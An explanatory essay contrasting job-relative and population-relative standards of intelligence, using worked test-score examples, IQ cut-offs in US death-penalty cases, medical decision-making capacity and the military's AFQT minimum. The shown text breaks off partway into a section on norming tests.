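# Defining intelligence by the job or by comparison with people, and setting a minimum

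## Ranking people, meeting a job's demands and setting a minimum

Intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. People judge the intelligence of a person or a machine by two standards. A job-relative standard judges ability by whether it meets the demands of a stated task or job. A population-relative standard judges ability by position among a group of people, such as above or below the average adult. Employers, armies, courts and examiners use both, sometimes within a single decision. So do AI developers when they argue over whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed label for AI with broad, roughly human-level ability. How much ability is enough is a separate question. A floor is the least ability that counts as enough for a stated purpose, and a cut score is the test score at which someone sets that floor.

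### Three applicants and one test

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe apply to be dispatchers at an ambulance station, and the station gives them a 40-item test. Adults score 20 on average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average) of 5. The station knows from experience that people who score below 24 cannot keep up with the calls. Ana scores 29, Ben 22 and Chloe 17.

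Ben did better than about two adults in three, but he cannot do the job. A manager who asked only for someone "above average" would hire him.

A different job, sorting parcels at a depot, requires a score of 15. All three people can do it, including Chloe, who did worse than most adults.

Ben's percentile depends on the reference group, meaning the people whose scores fix what a rank, percentile or average means. If the reference group is changed to university graduates, whose average on this test is, say, 26 with a standard deviation of 4, Ben falls from the 66th percentile to the 16th. His score and the jobs' demands have not changed, so he can still sort parcels but cannot dispatch ambulances.

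| Applicant | Score out of 40 | Percentile among adults | Percentile among graduates | Can dispatch (needs 24) | Can sort parcels (needs 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 29 | 96th | 77th | yes | yes |
| Ben | 22 | 66th | 16th | no | yes |
| Chloe | 17 | 27th | 1st | no | yes |

(The percentiles assume that scores in both groups follow the bell curve.)

The example shows why setting a minimum is a separate question from the other two. Say the station has one vacancy and Ana withdraws. If the station hired by rank alone, it would take Ben because he is now at the top, whether or not he meets the minimum. If Ana stays and a fourth applicant scores 35, both clear the minimum of 24, and the station needs some other reason to prefer one of them. The example is simplified, since real work rarely has a sharp difference between scores of 23 and 24, and a test measures only part of what a job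 takes.

### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scores

Testing specialists call this the difference between norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scores. A norm-referenced score gives the test-taker's rank within a reference group, while a criterion-referenced score shows which tasks the test-taker can do, regardless of how others perform. The psychologist Robert Glaser introduced the term "criterion-referenced" in a 1962 book chapter with David Klaus and popularized it in a short 1963 article in *American Psychologist*.

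Glaser's reasons were practical, according to W. James Popham, an education researcher who took part in the early debates. Popham's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), published by ASCD, an American association of educators, describes how Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees during the Second World War by comparing their scores with those of earlier trainees. This suited the military, which had a limited number of places and wanted the best people for them. After the war Glaser took up programmed instruction, in which students work through material in small steps and must get each step right before the next. Its designers kept revising their materials until nearly everyone learned what they were supposed to learn. Nearly everyone then scored close to the top, so there was little difference between scores by which to rank students.

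Popham's example is a spelling test that samples a list of 250 hard words. A pupil who spells 90 percent of the tested words correctly has, on a criterion-referenced reading, mastered about 90 percent of the list. On a norm-referenced reading, she might stand at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how well the comparison group can spell. Popham insists that the two terms describe interpretations of a test, not the test itself. A school district might write a mathematics test to check three particular skills and some years later, without changing the items, draw up tables that place each pupil among earlier pupils.

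Many people take the word "criterion" to mean the pass mark, and this has caused a good deal of trouble. Glaser's central passage describes a continuum from no proficiency to perfect performance, and a score that shows "what the individual can or cannot do" at some point along it. The passage doesn't require a line between passing and failing. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, traced how that line was added. In 1962 Robert Mager, in a popular handbook for teachers, urged them to write a minimum acceptable performance into every teaching objective. In 1969 Popham and a colleague, T. R. Husek, combined Mager's vocabulary with Glaser's and defined "criterion" as "performance standard". By 1976, four of the five papers at a conference session on criterion-referenced testing were about the mathematics of cut-off scores. Glaser told Glass that he had meant the word in its older, classic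 sense from psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, where a criterion is the real behaviour that a test is supposed to predict, such as how fast and accurately an employee works a cash register.

Writers disagree about how far Glaser himself was responsible for this. Glass treats the 1963 article's one sentence about minimum levels as a lapse. Livingston gives that sentence more weight in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing* (1980). He finds two ideas in the article, an absolute standard and a detailed description of behaviour, and thinks later researchers answered the same questions differently because they stressed one or the other. Popham also finds the article ambiguous, and admits that he and Husek did not help to clarify it.

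The quarrel matters here because describing everything Ben can do doesn't settle how much is enough. Glass went further, arguing that any such minimum can only be set arbitrarily. Part of his evidence came from a reading test for second-grade pupils, in which two items tested the same narrow skill, telling the spelling "ir" from similar spellings. When the word was "firm", 56 percent of pupils were right, compared with 88 percent when it was "girl". A rule such as "eight out of ten correct" would therefore be much harder or easier to meet depending on which words the test-writer happened to pick.

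That objection is strong against a teacher who chooses 80 percent because it sounds rigorous, but weaker against the ambulance station, which set its cut score of 24 by watching who kept up with the calls. Even so, 24 is only right for this set of items. With harder items the same dispatchers might score 18, and 18 would be the right cut score for the same work.

### The deviation IQ

The best-known norm-referenced score is the IQ. The modern version, the deviation IQ, is a rank within an age group expressed on a scale with mean 100 and standard deviation 15:

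IQ = 100 + 15z, where z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the person's score on the test, m is the average score in the person's age group, and s is the standard deviation in that group. So z counts how many standard deviations the person stands above or below the average. If all adults formed one age group, Ana's 29 items would give z = 1.8 and an IQ of 127. Ben would have an IQ of 106 and Chloe 91. Put the graduates' average and spread into the formula instead, and the same three performances come out at 111, 85 and 66. (No tester would do this, since IQ tests take the general population as their reference group, but the arithmetic shows how much of the number comes from the group.)

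An IQ is a rank. When scores follow the bell curve, each IQ corresponds to one percentile, so 100 is the 50th, 115 is the 84th and 130 is about the 98th. Unlike height in centimetres, the IQ scale is anchored at the average and has no zero that means "none", so a person with an IQ of 140 does not have twice as much intelligence as a person with an IQ of 70. Testers rank people against others of their own age, so a ten-year-old with an IQ of 120 will usually solve fewer problems than an adult with an IQ of 100.

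Suppose better schooling allows every adult to answer four more items, and the extra items reflect skills that dispatchers use. The publisher then tests a new sample and updates the average from 20 to 24. Everyone's IQ stays the same, so Ben's is still 106, but he now answers 26 items and can do the job.

An employer can still use IQ scores. Within one test and one reference group, people with higher IQs get more items right, so the station could convert its minimum of 24 correct items into an IQ of 112. That minimum would still be based on the job, but expressed relative to a population, and it would work well enough until the publisher updated the average. An IQ of 112 would then correspond to 28 correct items, and the station would turn away Ben, who gets 26 right and can now do the work, even though the job's demands hadn't changed.

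### Two meanings of "absolute"

People often think of comparison with the average human as the absolute standard, and of fitness for a job as the relative one. This is understandable, because Ben is above average whether he applies to the ambulance station or the parcel depot, while his fitness depends on the job.

Testing specialists use the word "absolute" in the opposite way. Glaser, as quoted by Livingston, wrote that criterion-referenced measures depend on "an absolute standard of quality". Popham likewise calls criterion-referencing the absolute strategy and ranking the relative one, because a criterion-referenced result doesn't depend on anyone else's performance.

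Both uses of "absolute" describe a standard that stays fixed in one respect. A comparison with the average adult stays the same across jobs, but it shifts when the population gets better or worse, or when the examiner picks a different population. A comparison with a job's demands shifts with the job but not with the population. Calling either standard "absolute" is therefore misleading, since each is relative to something. Even Ben's count of 22 correct answers is relative to the items that somebody chose to write. To understand a claim about intelligence, it helps to know what the speaker is comparing the ability with, and the terms "job-relative" and "population-relative" at least indicate this.

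### "Intelligent" and "intelligent enough to"

People can easily leave that answer out in ordinary speech, and philosophers have studied how. Geach (1956), in *Good and Evil*, sorted adjectives by how they combine with nouns. He called "red" a predicative adjective because "that is a red car" splits into "that is a car" and "that is red". If one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with keener eyes can see that it is a car, together they know it is a red car. "Big" is an attributive adjective, so "this is a big flea" can't be split this way. If it meant "this is a flea, and this is big", a big flea would have to be a big animal, since fleas are animals. Geach also classed "good" as attributive, since nobody can find out that something is a good car by learning from one informant that it is good and from another that it is a car.

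Like "big", "intelligent" implies a standard that depends on what is being described. An intelligent sheepdog does not meet the standard for veterinary surgeons, and a clever six-year-old cannot do most of what an ordinary adult can. If someone says only "she is intelligent", the listener has to infer the noun that sets the standard, such as "child" or "surgeon".

Geach's attributive adjectives depend on their nouns in more than one way, and the difference matches the one between the two standards. Whether a flea is big depends on the other fleas, so a big flea would stop being big if all the others doubled in size. Whether a knife is good depends on what knives are for. If every other knife went blunt, a poor knife would become the best one available, but it would still be poor. "Big flea" is therefore a population-relative judgment and "good knife" a job-relative one. "Intelligent" can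 be used either way, so two people can argue about whether a person or a machine is intelligent while one judges by comparison with a population and the other by the demands of a job.

Geach also argued that a word's standard can vary with what the word is applied to without making the word ambiguous or just an expression of taste. The number by which one multiplies a number to get its square differs from case to case, but "square" is not ambiguous, and each number has a definite square. Similarly, no single score makes a person able to do every job, but the requirement for a particular job can be quite definite.

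*What Is an Attributive Adjective?* criticizes his distinction because he never explains what it is for a phrase to "split up logically", so readers have to reconstruct the idea from his examples. The complaint has some force in the case of "big". A biologist at a microscope can say "that's big" without mentioning fleas, and her colleague will understand. So the flea argument may break down only because the comparison changes from fleas to animals halfway through, and the grammar of the noun may have little to do with it. But "big" still requires a comparison, even when no noun supplies it.

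Linguists have since further divided gradable adjectives, which allow degrees ("taller", "very tall"), into relative and absolute ones. Relative adjectives such as "tall" and "expensive" have no threshold of their own. Speakers take one from a comparison class, the set of things they have in mind for comparison. This threshold is vague, so there is no exact height at which a basketball player becomes tall. The threshold for an absolute adjective is at one end of its scale. "Wet" has a minimum standard because any water on a shirt makes it wet, while "full" has a maximum standard because a glass is full only when it can hold no more.

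"Intelligent" is a relative word, like "tall". Having some intelligence isn't enough to count as intelligent, so the word's meaning doesn't supply a minimum, and anyone who wants one has to base it on something else. The word also doesn't simply mean "above average". Ben's score of 106 is above average, but few people would call him intelligent for that alone.

English speakers usually introduce a requirement with the word "enough". *The Meaning of Too, Enough, and So... That* (2003), a study in formal semantics (the branch of linguistics that analyses meaning with logical tools), treats "enough" as a comparison between, roughly, how much of a quality someone has and how much the thing named after "to" requires. "Ben is intelligent enough to sort parcels" doesn't mention other people, and it would stay true if everyone else became far more intelligent. "Intelligent" on its own invites a comparison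 with other people, which "enough to" replaces with a comparison to a requirement.

Semanticists disagree about whether "enough" means only that something reaches a minimum. *Enough, too, and causal dependence* (2018) holds that this is all the word means by itself. Yet "Mary was clever enough to leave early yesterday" implies that Mary did leave early, which reaching a minimum would not guarantee. The paper explains this by taking the whole sentence to mean that she left early because she was clever enough. In *On the role of causation in sufficiency and excess*, Erlewine (2025) argues for an account of "enough" based on causation, against the many earlier accounts based on a minimum degree.

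This grammatical distinction matters when judging an applicant. She can reach 24 on the station's test and still fail as a dispatcher because she lacks patience or a clear voice, just as a person can be old enough to drive but never drive because she is blind. If a manager calls the applicant "intelligent enough to do the job" on the day of the test, he can only mean that she has reached a minimum on one ability among several. If he uses the same words after she has done the job well for a year, he means that her intelligence helped her do it well.

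### The case for each standard

The argument for a job-relative standard is that it predicts what someone can do in a particular job. The station needs people to answer calls, so once it knows that Ben falls short of what the work takes, his rank among adults is irrelevant to its decision. Everyone can pass a job-relative standard, or everyone can fail, so it can also show that a whole group has improved. Ranking the group's members cannot show this, because half of them are always in the lower half.

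Defining intelligence by the job requires somebody to describe the demands of each job, and the history of school testing suggests that this is hard to do well. Popham recalls that the behavioural objectives movement of the late 1960s and early 1970s failed because it asked teachers to track hundreds of separate aims. Some specialists wrote three to five single-spaced pages to describe a single skill, and busy teachers were less likely to read longer descriptions. Descriptions can also be too broad. Popham cites a plan to report that pupils can "read closely and analytically", from which a teacher couldn't tell what the test had measured. Even a good description of dispatching doesn't help an employer who wants to know whether Chloe could keep accounts.

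A population-relative standard takes less work to apply, because one test result can be used for many jobs. It puts a dispatcher and a bookkeeper on the same scale. More importantly, it can be used before anyone knows what the job will be, even for jobs nobody has thought of yet. An army that assigns recruits to jobs after they enlist, or a school choosing pupils whose careers are twenty years away, cannot look up the demands of those jobs in advance.

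This case rests on the tendency of people who do better than most on one mental task to do better on others too. Ana's rank on the station's test is therefore some evidence of how she would do at work the test didn't cover. The evidence is only statistical, since plenty of people are quick with numbers and slow with words. It is also specific to humans. A route-planning program can find the quickest road better than any taxi driver, but that doesn't show it could calm a frightened caller. Ana's higher rank suggests that she would probably do better than Ben at some new job, but whether either of them would do it adequately depends on what the job requires.

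## Two legal minimums: an IQ of 70 and the capacity to decide

The French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built the first practical intelligence test. Their 1908 version had tasks for each age from three to thirteen, and a child's mental level was roughly the highest age at which the child failed no more than one task. This measure compares a child with other children. But Binet and Simon also needed a minimum for adults, to mark where mild mental disability ends, and they based it on what life demands. *Development of Intelligence*, the English translation of their work, describes a normal person as someone who can live without a guardian, can earn enough to meet his own needs, and has enough intelligence to keep "the social rank of his parents".

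They accepted that a peasant who is normal in the fields may therefore be a "moron" (then a clinical term for the mildest degree of disability) in the city. His mind is the same in both places, but city life is more demanding.

The condition about parents fits badly with the other two. It classes an attorney's son who can only do menial work as a moron, even if he supports himself and runs his own life. The same ability counts as normal in a poor family and defective in a rich one, though a family's wealth has little to do with whether someone needs a guardian.

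Binet and Simon set their cut score much as the ambulance station found its 24. They examined 20 working-class adults in custodial care in Parisian hospitals, and none got past the level of a nine- or ten-year-old. They then chose six tasks that seemed to depend more on intelligence than on experience, such as putting weights in order, defining abstract words and finding rhymes. None of the inmates could do even three. They called an adult who could do four normal, meaning only that he was intelligent enough to live outside an institution. They vouched for this line only for working people in the Paris region. Even there it was shaky, because testing 20 inmates could not show how many people who manage well outside would also have failed.

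### Two standard deviations below average

Modern definitions of intellectual disability still include everyday functioning, but they add a comparison with other people. A person must have intellectual functioning well below average and serious trouble with everyday skills, and must have had both problems since childhood. For the first criterion, clinicians look for an IQ about two standard deviations below the mean, which on the deviation IQ scale is 100 − 2 × 15 = 70.

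If scores follow the bell curve, about 2.3 percent of people fall below an IQ of 70, because the scale is built to produce that share. Even if everybody now below the line learned to budget, read a lease and hold a job, new norms would put 2.3 percent there again. The share would also stay the same if life became so complicated that 10 percent of people could no longer cope. A government therefore can't use the line to work out how many of its citizens need help. Finding out what people at 69 can't do that people at 71 can requires other evidence.

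### When the norms get old

An IQ score of 70 marks a lower position in the current population as a test's norms age. For about a century, Americans answered more and more items correctly on the same tests, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect, after James Flynn. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) gives the traditional American rate as 3 points a decade. A test with old norms compares people with an earlier, lower-scoring population, which inflates their scores. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD) therefore tells clinicians to subtract 0.3 points for every year since the publisher collected the norms.

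Take a man who scores 74 on a test whose norms are 20 years old:

inflation = 0.3 × 20 = 6 points

corrected IQ = 74 − 6 = 68

The correction moves him from above the line to below it. Across the whole population, only people who would score below 64 on today's norms score below 70 on those old ones. They make up about 0.8 percent of adults, instead of the 2.3 percent who score below 70 on today's norms. Without the correction, nearly two thirds of the people who should fall below the line would score above it.

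But the rate may have changed. In 2023, 186 people aged 16 to 90 took both the old and the new edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the leading IQ test for adults, and 98 sixteen-year-olds took the new edition and the children's version. Testers varied the order so that practice would not favour one test. Winter and colleagues calculated the Flynn effect from each set of results and got 1.2 points a decade both times. At that rate, scores inflate by 2.4 points over 20 years, and the man's corrected IQ is 71.6, which puts him above 70 again.

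Winter and colleagues warn that the samples were small and that the result does not apply to children. They also cite a 2019 study by Platt and colleagues of more than 10,000 adolescents, whose scores on a reasoning test rose by 3.5 points a decade among those with IQs above 130 and fell by 4.9 points among those below 70. If adults followed that pattern, the standard correction would adjust scores in the wrong direction for the people it is meant to protect. Results from one kind of test given to teenagers aren't enough to justify dropping the correction, but they are a good reason to doubt that a single rate fits everybody.

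### Atkins, Hall and Moore

In the United States, a few IQ points either side of 70 can determine whether a state may execute someone. The Supreme Court justices recounted the history of this rule in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). It began with Daryl Atkins, whom a Virginia jury sentenced to death for murder. One psychologist had told the jury that Atkins had an IQ of 59, and another that his intelligence was at least average. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Court ruled that executing intellectually disabled people is cruel and unusual punishment, which the Eighth Amendment forbids. It doubted that such executions measurably served deterrence or retribution. The Court left the states to decide who counts as intellectually disabled. Alabama, for instance, required an IQ of 70 or below and substantial deficits in everyday behaviour, both of which had to appear before the age of 18.

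An IQ score is less exact than a cut-off of 70 implies. Psychologists define a person's "true" score as the average they would get over many independent retests. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a single result and that average. If a man scores 72 on a test with a standard error of 3, the range from 69 to 75 has about a 68 percent chance of covering his true score, and the range from 66 to 78 has about a 95 percent chance.

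Florida had ignored the margin of error in IQ tests. Its courts considered other evidence of disability only if a prisoner had a score of 70 or below, and the prisoner in *Hall v. Florida* (2014) had seven valid scores between 71 and 80. The Supreme Court held that a state may set its cutoff at 70 but must allow for the test's error, and that Hall must have the chance to show how he had functioned over his lifetime.

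In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the prisoner had an IQ score of 74, which meant a range of 69 to 79 once the test's imprecision was included. The Texas court had reasoned that he was probably depressed and not trying very hard, so his true score must lie in the upper part of the range. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because facts about one test-taker cannot narrow a range that comes from the test's own imprecision. The range still extended below 70, so the Texas court had to consider his everyday functioning.

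### Five scores above 70

Neither ruling settled how to treat several scores from the same person. An Alabama court sentenced Joseph Clifton Smith to death for beating a man to death during a robbery in 1997. He had scored 75 in 1979 and 74 in 1982, while at school, and as an adult he scored 72 in 1998, 78 in 2014 and 74 in 2017. (The years come from a radio station's news report, WHEE's *Supreme Court narrowly spares ‘intellectually disabled’ murderer from execution*.) A federal district court called it a close case, looked at his everyday functioning and found him intellectually disabled. The appeals court agreed, at first because the margin of error around his lowest score reached down to 69. When the Supreme Court asked whether that alone had decided the matter, the appeals court replied that it had weighed all the scores together with the expert testimony.

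The Supreme Court heard the case in December 2025. On 21 May 2026 it dismissed Alabama's appeal in a single sentence, without giving reasons, so the ruling in Smith's favour stands. Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joined the three liberal justices in the majority (Associated Press, 2026, *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama’s bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*).

The only reasoning comes from individual justices. Sonia Sotomayor, joined only by Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that the Supreme Court had no basis for a decision. Alabama now wanted courts to combine scores by some formula, but it had never asked the lower courts to do so, and none of the three experts, including its own, had combined them. All sides agreed that the Constitution prescribes no single method.

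Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought the Court should have offered guidance, and he described three acceptable ways to assess multiple IQ scores. A court can have experts calculate a composite from all the scores, take the median if the error ranges overlap (Smith's median is 74), or let an expert judge where the scores cluster. If any of these methods puts a prisoner's true IQ above 70, Alito would let the court reject the claim on that ground alone. John Roberts, Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch joined that part of the dissent.

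Alito is right about the statistics of the lowest score. The true score is least likely to be at the edge of an error range, and the lowest of five results is a poor guide to the other four. He imagines a pupil tested every year for twelve years who gets ten scores of 90 or more, one in the 80s and a single 71. Under a rule based only on the 71, a court would have to examine whether this pupil is disabled. Averaging repeated tests also reduces random error. If each of Smith's five tests had a standard error of 3 points and the errors were independent, his average of 74.6 would have a standard error of 3/√5, or about 1.3 points, and 70 would be more than three standard errors away.

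But averaging removes only the errors that vary from test to test. The *Hall* majority had pointed out that a flawed test, or a consistent flaw in giving it, can produce the same wrong score again and again. Old norms are one such flaw. If five tests had norms that were 15 years old on average, the correction of 0.3 points a year would lower their average score by 4.5 points, from 74.6 to about 70.

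Experts disagree about whether measurement error is more likely to make scores too low or too high. Alito cites psychologists who trust the higher scores, because tiredness, anxiety or faking can lower a result while hardly anything raises it. Sotomayor cites the AAIDD, which argued that when all of a person's scores lie near the boundary, the true score may be lower still because of regression to the mean. For a single score this is backwards, since regression moves the best estimate towards 100. A better argument for the AAIDD's conclusion is that scoring low five times is rarer than scoring low once, so a composite of five low scores lies below their average. This does not help Smith much, because if his tests correlated with each other at 0.92, as Winter and colleagues report for the two editions of the adult test, the composite would be about 73.7.

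Under Oklahoma law, a prisoner with any IQ score above 75 does not count as intellectually disabled, so Smith's 78 would have ended his claim there. Ronnie Fuston had scores on both sides of 75 and lost his claim because of a single 81. A federal appeals court let that decision stand in August 2026 in *Fuston v. Quick* (Tymkovich, 2026). The court didn't have to approve of the rule, only to decide whether the state court had unreasonably applied law that the Supreme Court had clearly established.

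Rules like these make the outcome depend on how many times someone takes the test. With a standard error of 3, a person whose true IQ is 70 has about a 5 percent chance of scoring above 75 on one test, but about a 22 percent chance of doing so at least once in five tests. The appeals court's original rule in Smith's case has the opposite fault, because anyone with a single score of 73 or less would meet the IQ requirement. A person whose true IQ is 77 has about a 9 percent chance of scoring that low on one test and about a 38 percent chance of doing so at least once in five.

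The Congressional Research Service points out in *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* that the question remains open. Agreement among experts does not guarantee a result either. Totenberg (2026) reports in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* that a month after *Hamm* the Court declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño in Texas, although experts for both the defence and the state had found him ineligible for execution.

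### Everyday skills and blame

The second part of the definition, adaptive functioning, covers how well a person communicates, looks after himself and runs his own life. It is close to Binet and Simon's first two conditions. Smith's evidence included his school records, his family's testimony, his failure to keep a bank account and his trouble buying groceries. The Associated Press reported that at the time of the crime he did mathematics at a kindergarten level and read at a fourth-grade level. Thomas objected that Smith read at an eleventh-grade level on a later test, and that Smith's own expert admitted this did not fit with disability.

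People's abilities are uneven, so a judge has to decide how much their strengths make up for their weaknesses. In *Moore*, the Supreme Court told courts not to overemphasize strengths or rely on popular stereotypes of disability. Much still depends on the witnesses, and the district court admitted that Smith's case largely came down to which expert it believed. The setting also affects what a court can learn. Smith has spent about half his life on death row, where prisoners don't have to shop for food, so most of the evidence about his ability to live alone is decades old. Binet and Simon's peasant poses the reverse problem, because he manages in the fields but might not in the more demanding setting of a city.

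Alito raised a more basic objection in the Supreme Court. Courts spare disabled prisoners from execution because they are less to blame, but whether a man cooked his own meals or kept a bank account reveals little about blame. Before *Atkins*, a jury could assess blame more directly, by considering whether a defendant was less able than a normal adult to act deliberately, control his impulses or foresee the consequences of his actions.

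This is a good argument against relying only on groceries as evidence, but it works equally well against an IQ of 70. Doing worse than 98 percent of adults on a test of vocabulary and puzzles is at best indirect evidence about impulse control. Atkins's lawyers answered that juries could not reliably sort defendants when they judged such abilities one at a time, so the Constitution needed a category. A category needs a boundary that different courts can apply consistently. A number seems to provide one, but Smith's and Fuston's cases suggest that an IQ of 70 has not.

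Thomas would abolish the category and overrule *Atkins*. He wrote that the common law exempted only people who could not tell good from evil or understand what the law forbids. That minimum is defined by a task, and it is very low, since he put the IQ of the people it protected at around 25.

### Capacity for one decision at a time

The law on consent to medical treatment avoids rank almost entirely. In England and Wales the Mental Capacity Act 2005 starts from the presumption that every adult has capacity, meaning the ability to make a decision for himself. Anyone who disputes this has to show that the person cannot make a particular decision at the time when it is needed, and that an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain is the cause. A person cannot make a decision if he is unable to do any one of these things:

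- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain it for long enough to decide
- use or weigh it in reaching the decision
- communicate the decision by some means

Other people must first take all practicable steps to help him decide. An unwise choice does not by itself prove that he lacks capacity.

The test for capacity doesn't use an average or a percentile. A woman with an IQ of 65 may have the capacity to refuse a filling, if she understands that the tooth will go on hurting, but lack the capacity to remortgage her house. A professor with a high fever may be unable to make either decision on Tuesday but able to make both on Friday. A doctor can learn very little about his capacity on Tuesday from his IQ before the fever.

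The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave the best-known argument for this approach in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They argued that competence is always competence to do something, in this case to make a particular decision. Some decisions are harder than others, and a person's abilities vary from day to day, so calling someone "incompetent" in general is usually an overstatement. They also held that competence is a threshold. Some patients reason better than others, but the judgment must be yes or no because it settles whether the patient or somebody else decides. A brilliant patient therefore has no more right to refuse surgery than an ordinary patient who understands it well enough.

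### The MacArthur study

In *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, Grisso and Appelbaum (1995) measured how well patients in the United States could do the things that competence requires. In Worcester, Pittsburgh and Kansas City, they recruited 75 people in hospital with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. They matched each patient with someone from the community who did not have the illness, was of the same sex and race, and was similar in age, schooling and occupation.

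In the test of understanding, a researcher described a disorder and its treatments, first all at once and then a paragraph at a time, and the participant explained it back. A second test measured appreciation, the American courts' term for whether patients accept that they have the symptoms in their records and that treatment might help. The third test measured reasoning. Participants chose a treatment for a person in a story, and the researchers scored whether they had compared the options, thought about consequences and asked for more information. The test also included problems in logic and probability.

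The table below gives the percentages who scored in the "impaired" range. The last row gives the share who did adequately on every test they took.

| | Schizophrenia | Depression | Heart disease | Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 28.0 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | 24.0 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Appreciation | 22.6 | 11.9 | 2.4 | not tested |
| Adequate throughout | 48.1 | 76.1 | 87.8 | 96.0 |

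About three quarters of the patients with schizophrenia did adequately on any given test. This was strong evidence against the view, then still common in American disputes over treatment, that patients who need a psychiatric hospital necessarily cannot decide for themselves. The figures probably somewhat overstate the abilities of all the patient groups, since doctors kept some of the most disturbed patients out of the study.

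IQ would have been a poor substitute for these tests. Grisso and Appelbaum also gave participants three verbal parts of the Wechsler test. Among patients with depression, the verbal score correlated at 0.39 with understanding of the paragraph-by-paragraph version (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so it accounted for about 15 percent of the differences in patients' understanding. Among patients with schizophrenia, the correlation was 0.26. The verbal score was not significantly related to appreciation. Patients who saw no value in treatment mostly held beliefs that a small vocabulary doesn't explain. Those with schizophrenia mostly believed that treatment was meant to harm them, while those with depression mostly thought they were too sick for anything to help.

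The study did use rank in another way, to decide who was "impaired" in understanding or reasoning. The researchers set each cutoff so low that fewer than 5 percent of any community group fell within it. For understanding, this meant a score of 4 or less out of 10. They chose the cutoffs because such scores are rare, without working out how much a patient has to understand to choose a treatment. Grisso and Appelbaum acknowledge this and warn against reading the percentages as rates of legal incompetence. A patient who scores 4 may understand enough to accept an aspirin, and one who scores 7 may not understand enough to choose between two risky operations. The table shows which groups need a closer look, but the number of people who lacked capacity could be higher or lower than the number classed as impaired.

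Average understanding scores also rose when the researcher went through the information one paragraph at a time, from 4.7 to 6.2 in the schizophrenia group and from 6.1 to 8.4 among their matches in the community. Some apparent incapacity is therefore due to poor explanation, which is a reason for the English rule that people must be given help to decide before they are judged unable to.

### Raising the minimum with the risk

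Buchanan and Brock also made the more controversial claim that the ability a patient needs should rise with the expected harm of the choice. For example, a feverish man needs to understand very little to agree to low-risk antibiotics that will almost certainly save his life, but a great deal to refuse them.

The bioethicist Mark Wicclair objected that this lets the same man be competent to say yes and incompetent to say no. Either way, he has to understand the same illness, the same drug and the same prospect of dying. If both choices demand the same understanding, the extra requirement for refusing must have another source, probably the doctor's opinion that refusing is a mistake. Patients would then have the right to decide only when they agreed with their doctors.

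Brock replied that the minimum depends on more than the difficulty of the task. It marks the point at which respect for a patient's own choice outweighs the protection of his welfare, so it rises with the danger of the choice. Wrongly letting a confused man die is a worse error than wrongly overruling a man who refuses a flu jab. On this view, a patient can without contradiction be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, because the two choices have different consequences.

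The reply explains why more caution makes sense, but it doesn't quite show that the patient needs more ability. A doctor can require the same understanding whether the patient accepts or refuses treatment, but demand better evidence of it when a mistake would be fatal, such as a second interview or an independent opinion. *Hall* similarly keeps the line at 70 but doesn't allow an execution based on a score a few points above it without further examination. Under such a rule, a patient who plainly understands what he is refusing can refuse it, however bad the doctor thinks the choice is.

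Doctors tend to question a patient's competence only when the patient refuses treatment. Grisso and Appelbaum cite research in which about 7 percent of psychiatric inpatients refused. Their own figures suggest that between 23 and 52 percent of patients hospitalized with schizophrenia may have seriously impaired decision-making. Most of those patients agree to what the doctor proposes, and nobody checks whether they understood it. Grisso and Appelbaum thought that sending them all to court would cost too much and take too long. They suggested extra teaching for patients who score poorly, or having an independent clinician review whether the treatment is right for them.

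## The US military's minimum test score

The US armed forces decide who is able enough to serve by ranking applicants against other young people. Every applicant takes the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB). Four of its tests, covering verbal and mathematical ability, make up the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT). A conversion table turns the answers into a percentile from 1 to 99, relative to a national sample. According to the ASVAB Program's *ASVAB Norms*, that sample consisted of about 6,000 Americans who were between 18 and 23 on 1 June 1997. The services still compare today's applicants with this sample.

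The services group the percentiles into five categories, for which Warne (2026), in *Reassessing Project 100,000*, gives rough IQ equivalents.

| Category | AFQT percentile | Approximate IQ |
|---|---|---|
| I | 93–99 | 122 and over |
| II | 65–92 | 106–121 |
| III | 31–64 | 93–105 |
| IV | 10–30 | 81–92 |
| V | 1–9 | 80 and under |

*The "Misnorming" of the U.S. Military's Entrance Examination* (Angrist, 1993) recounts that in 1951 Congress barred the draft from taking men in Category V, and that the law now excludes volunteers in that category too. The United States Code's *Limitation on enlistment and induction of persons* (2024) limits people in Category IV to 4 percent of a service's new recruits in a year, or 20 percent if the Secretary of Defense agrees. An applicant without a high-school diploma normally has to reach the 31st percentile.

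The minimum is a rank and, like the IQ line of 70, puts a fixed share of the reference sample below it, about a tenth. But its purpose is tied to the job. Angrist describes the original aim as screening out people whom the services could not train to do a soldier's work. The services have also changed their minimums when they were short of people. Warne notes that they took a larger share of low scorers during the Second World War and the Korean War than during the Vietnam War.

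Changing the reference group can also disturb such a minimum. *Development and Evaluation of the 1997 ASVAB Score Scale* (Segall, 2004) documents the switch from a sample tested in 1980 to the 1997 sample. Army analysts then had to recalculate how many people would qualify for each family of jobs, and they recommended adjusting the cut scores, although the switch had not changed the jobs themselves.

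### A faulty conversion table

Testers work out what scores on a new test mean by norming it. They give the same people the new test and an old one whose percentiles they know, then match the scores reached by the same share of the group. If 70 percent of the group get at least 31 answers right on the new test, and 70 percent reach the 17th percentile on the old one, then 31 right answers become the 17th percentile.

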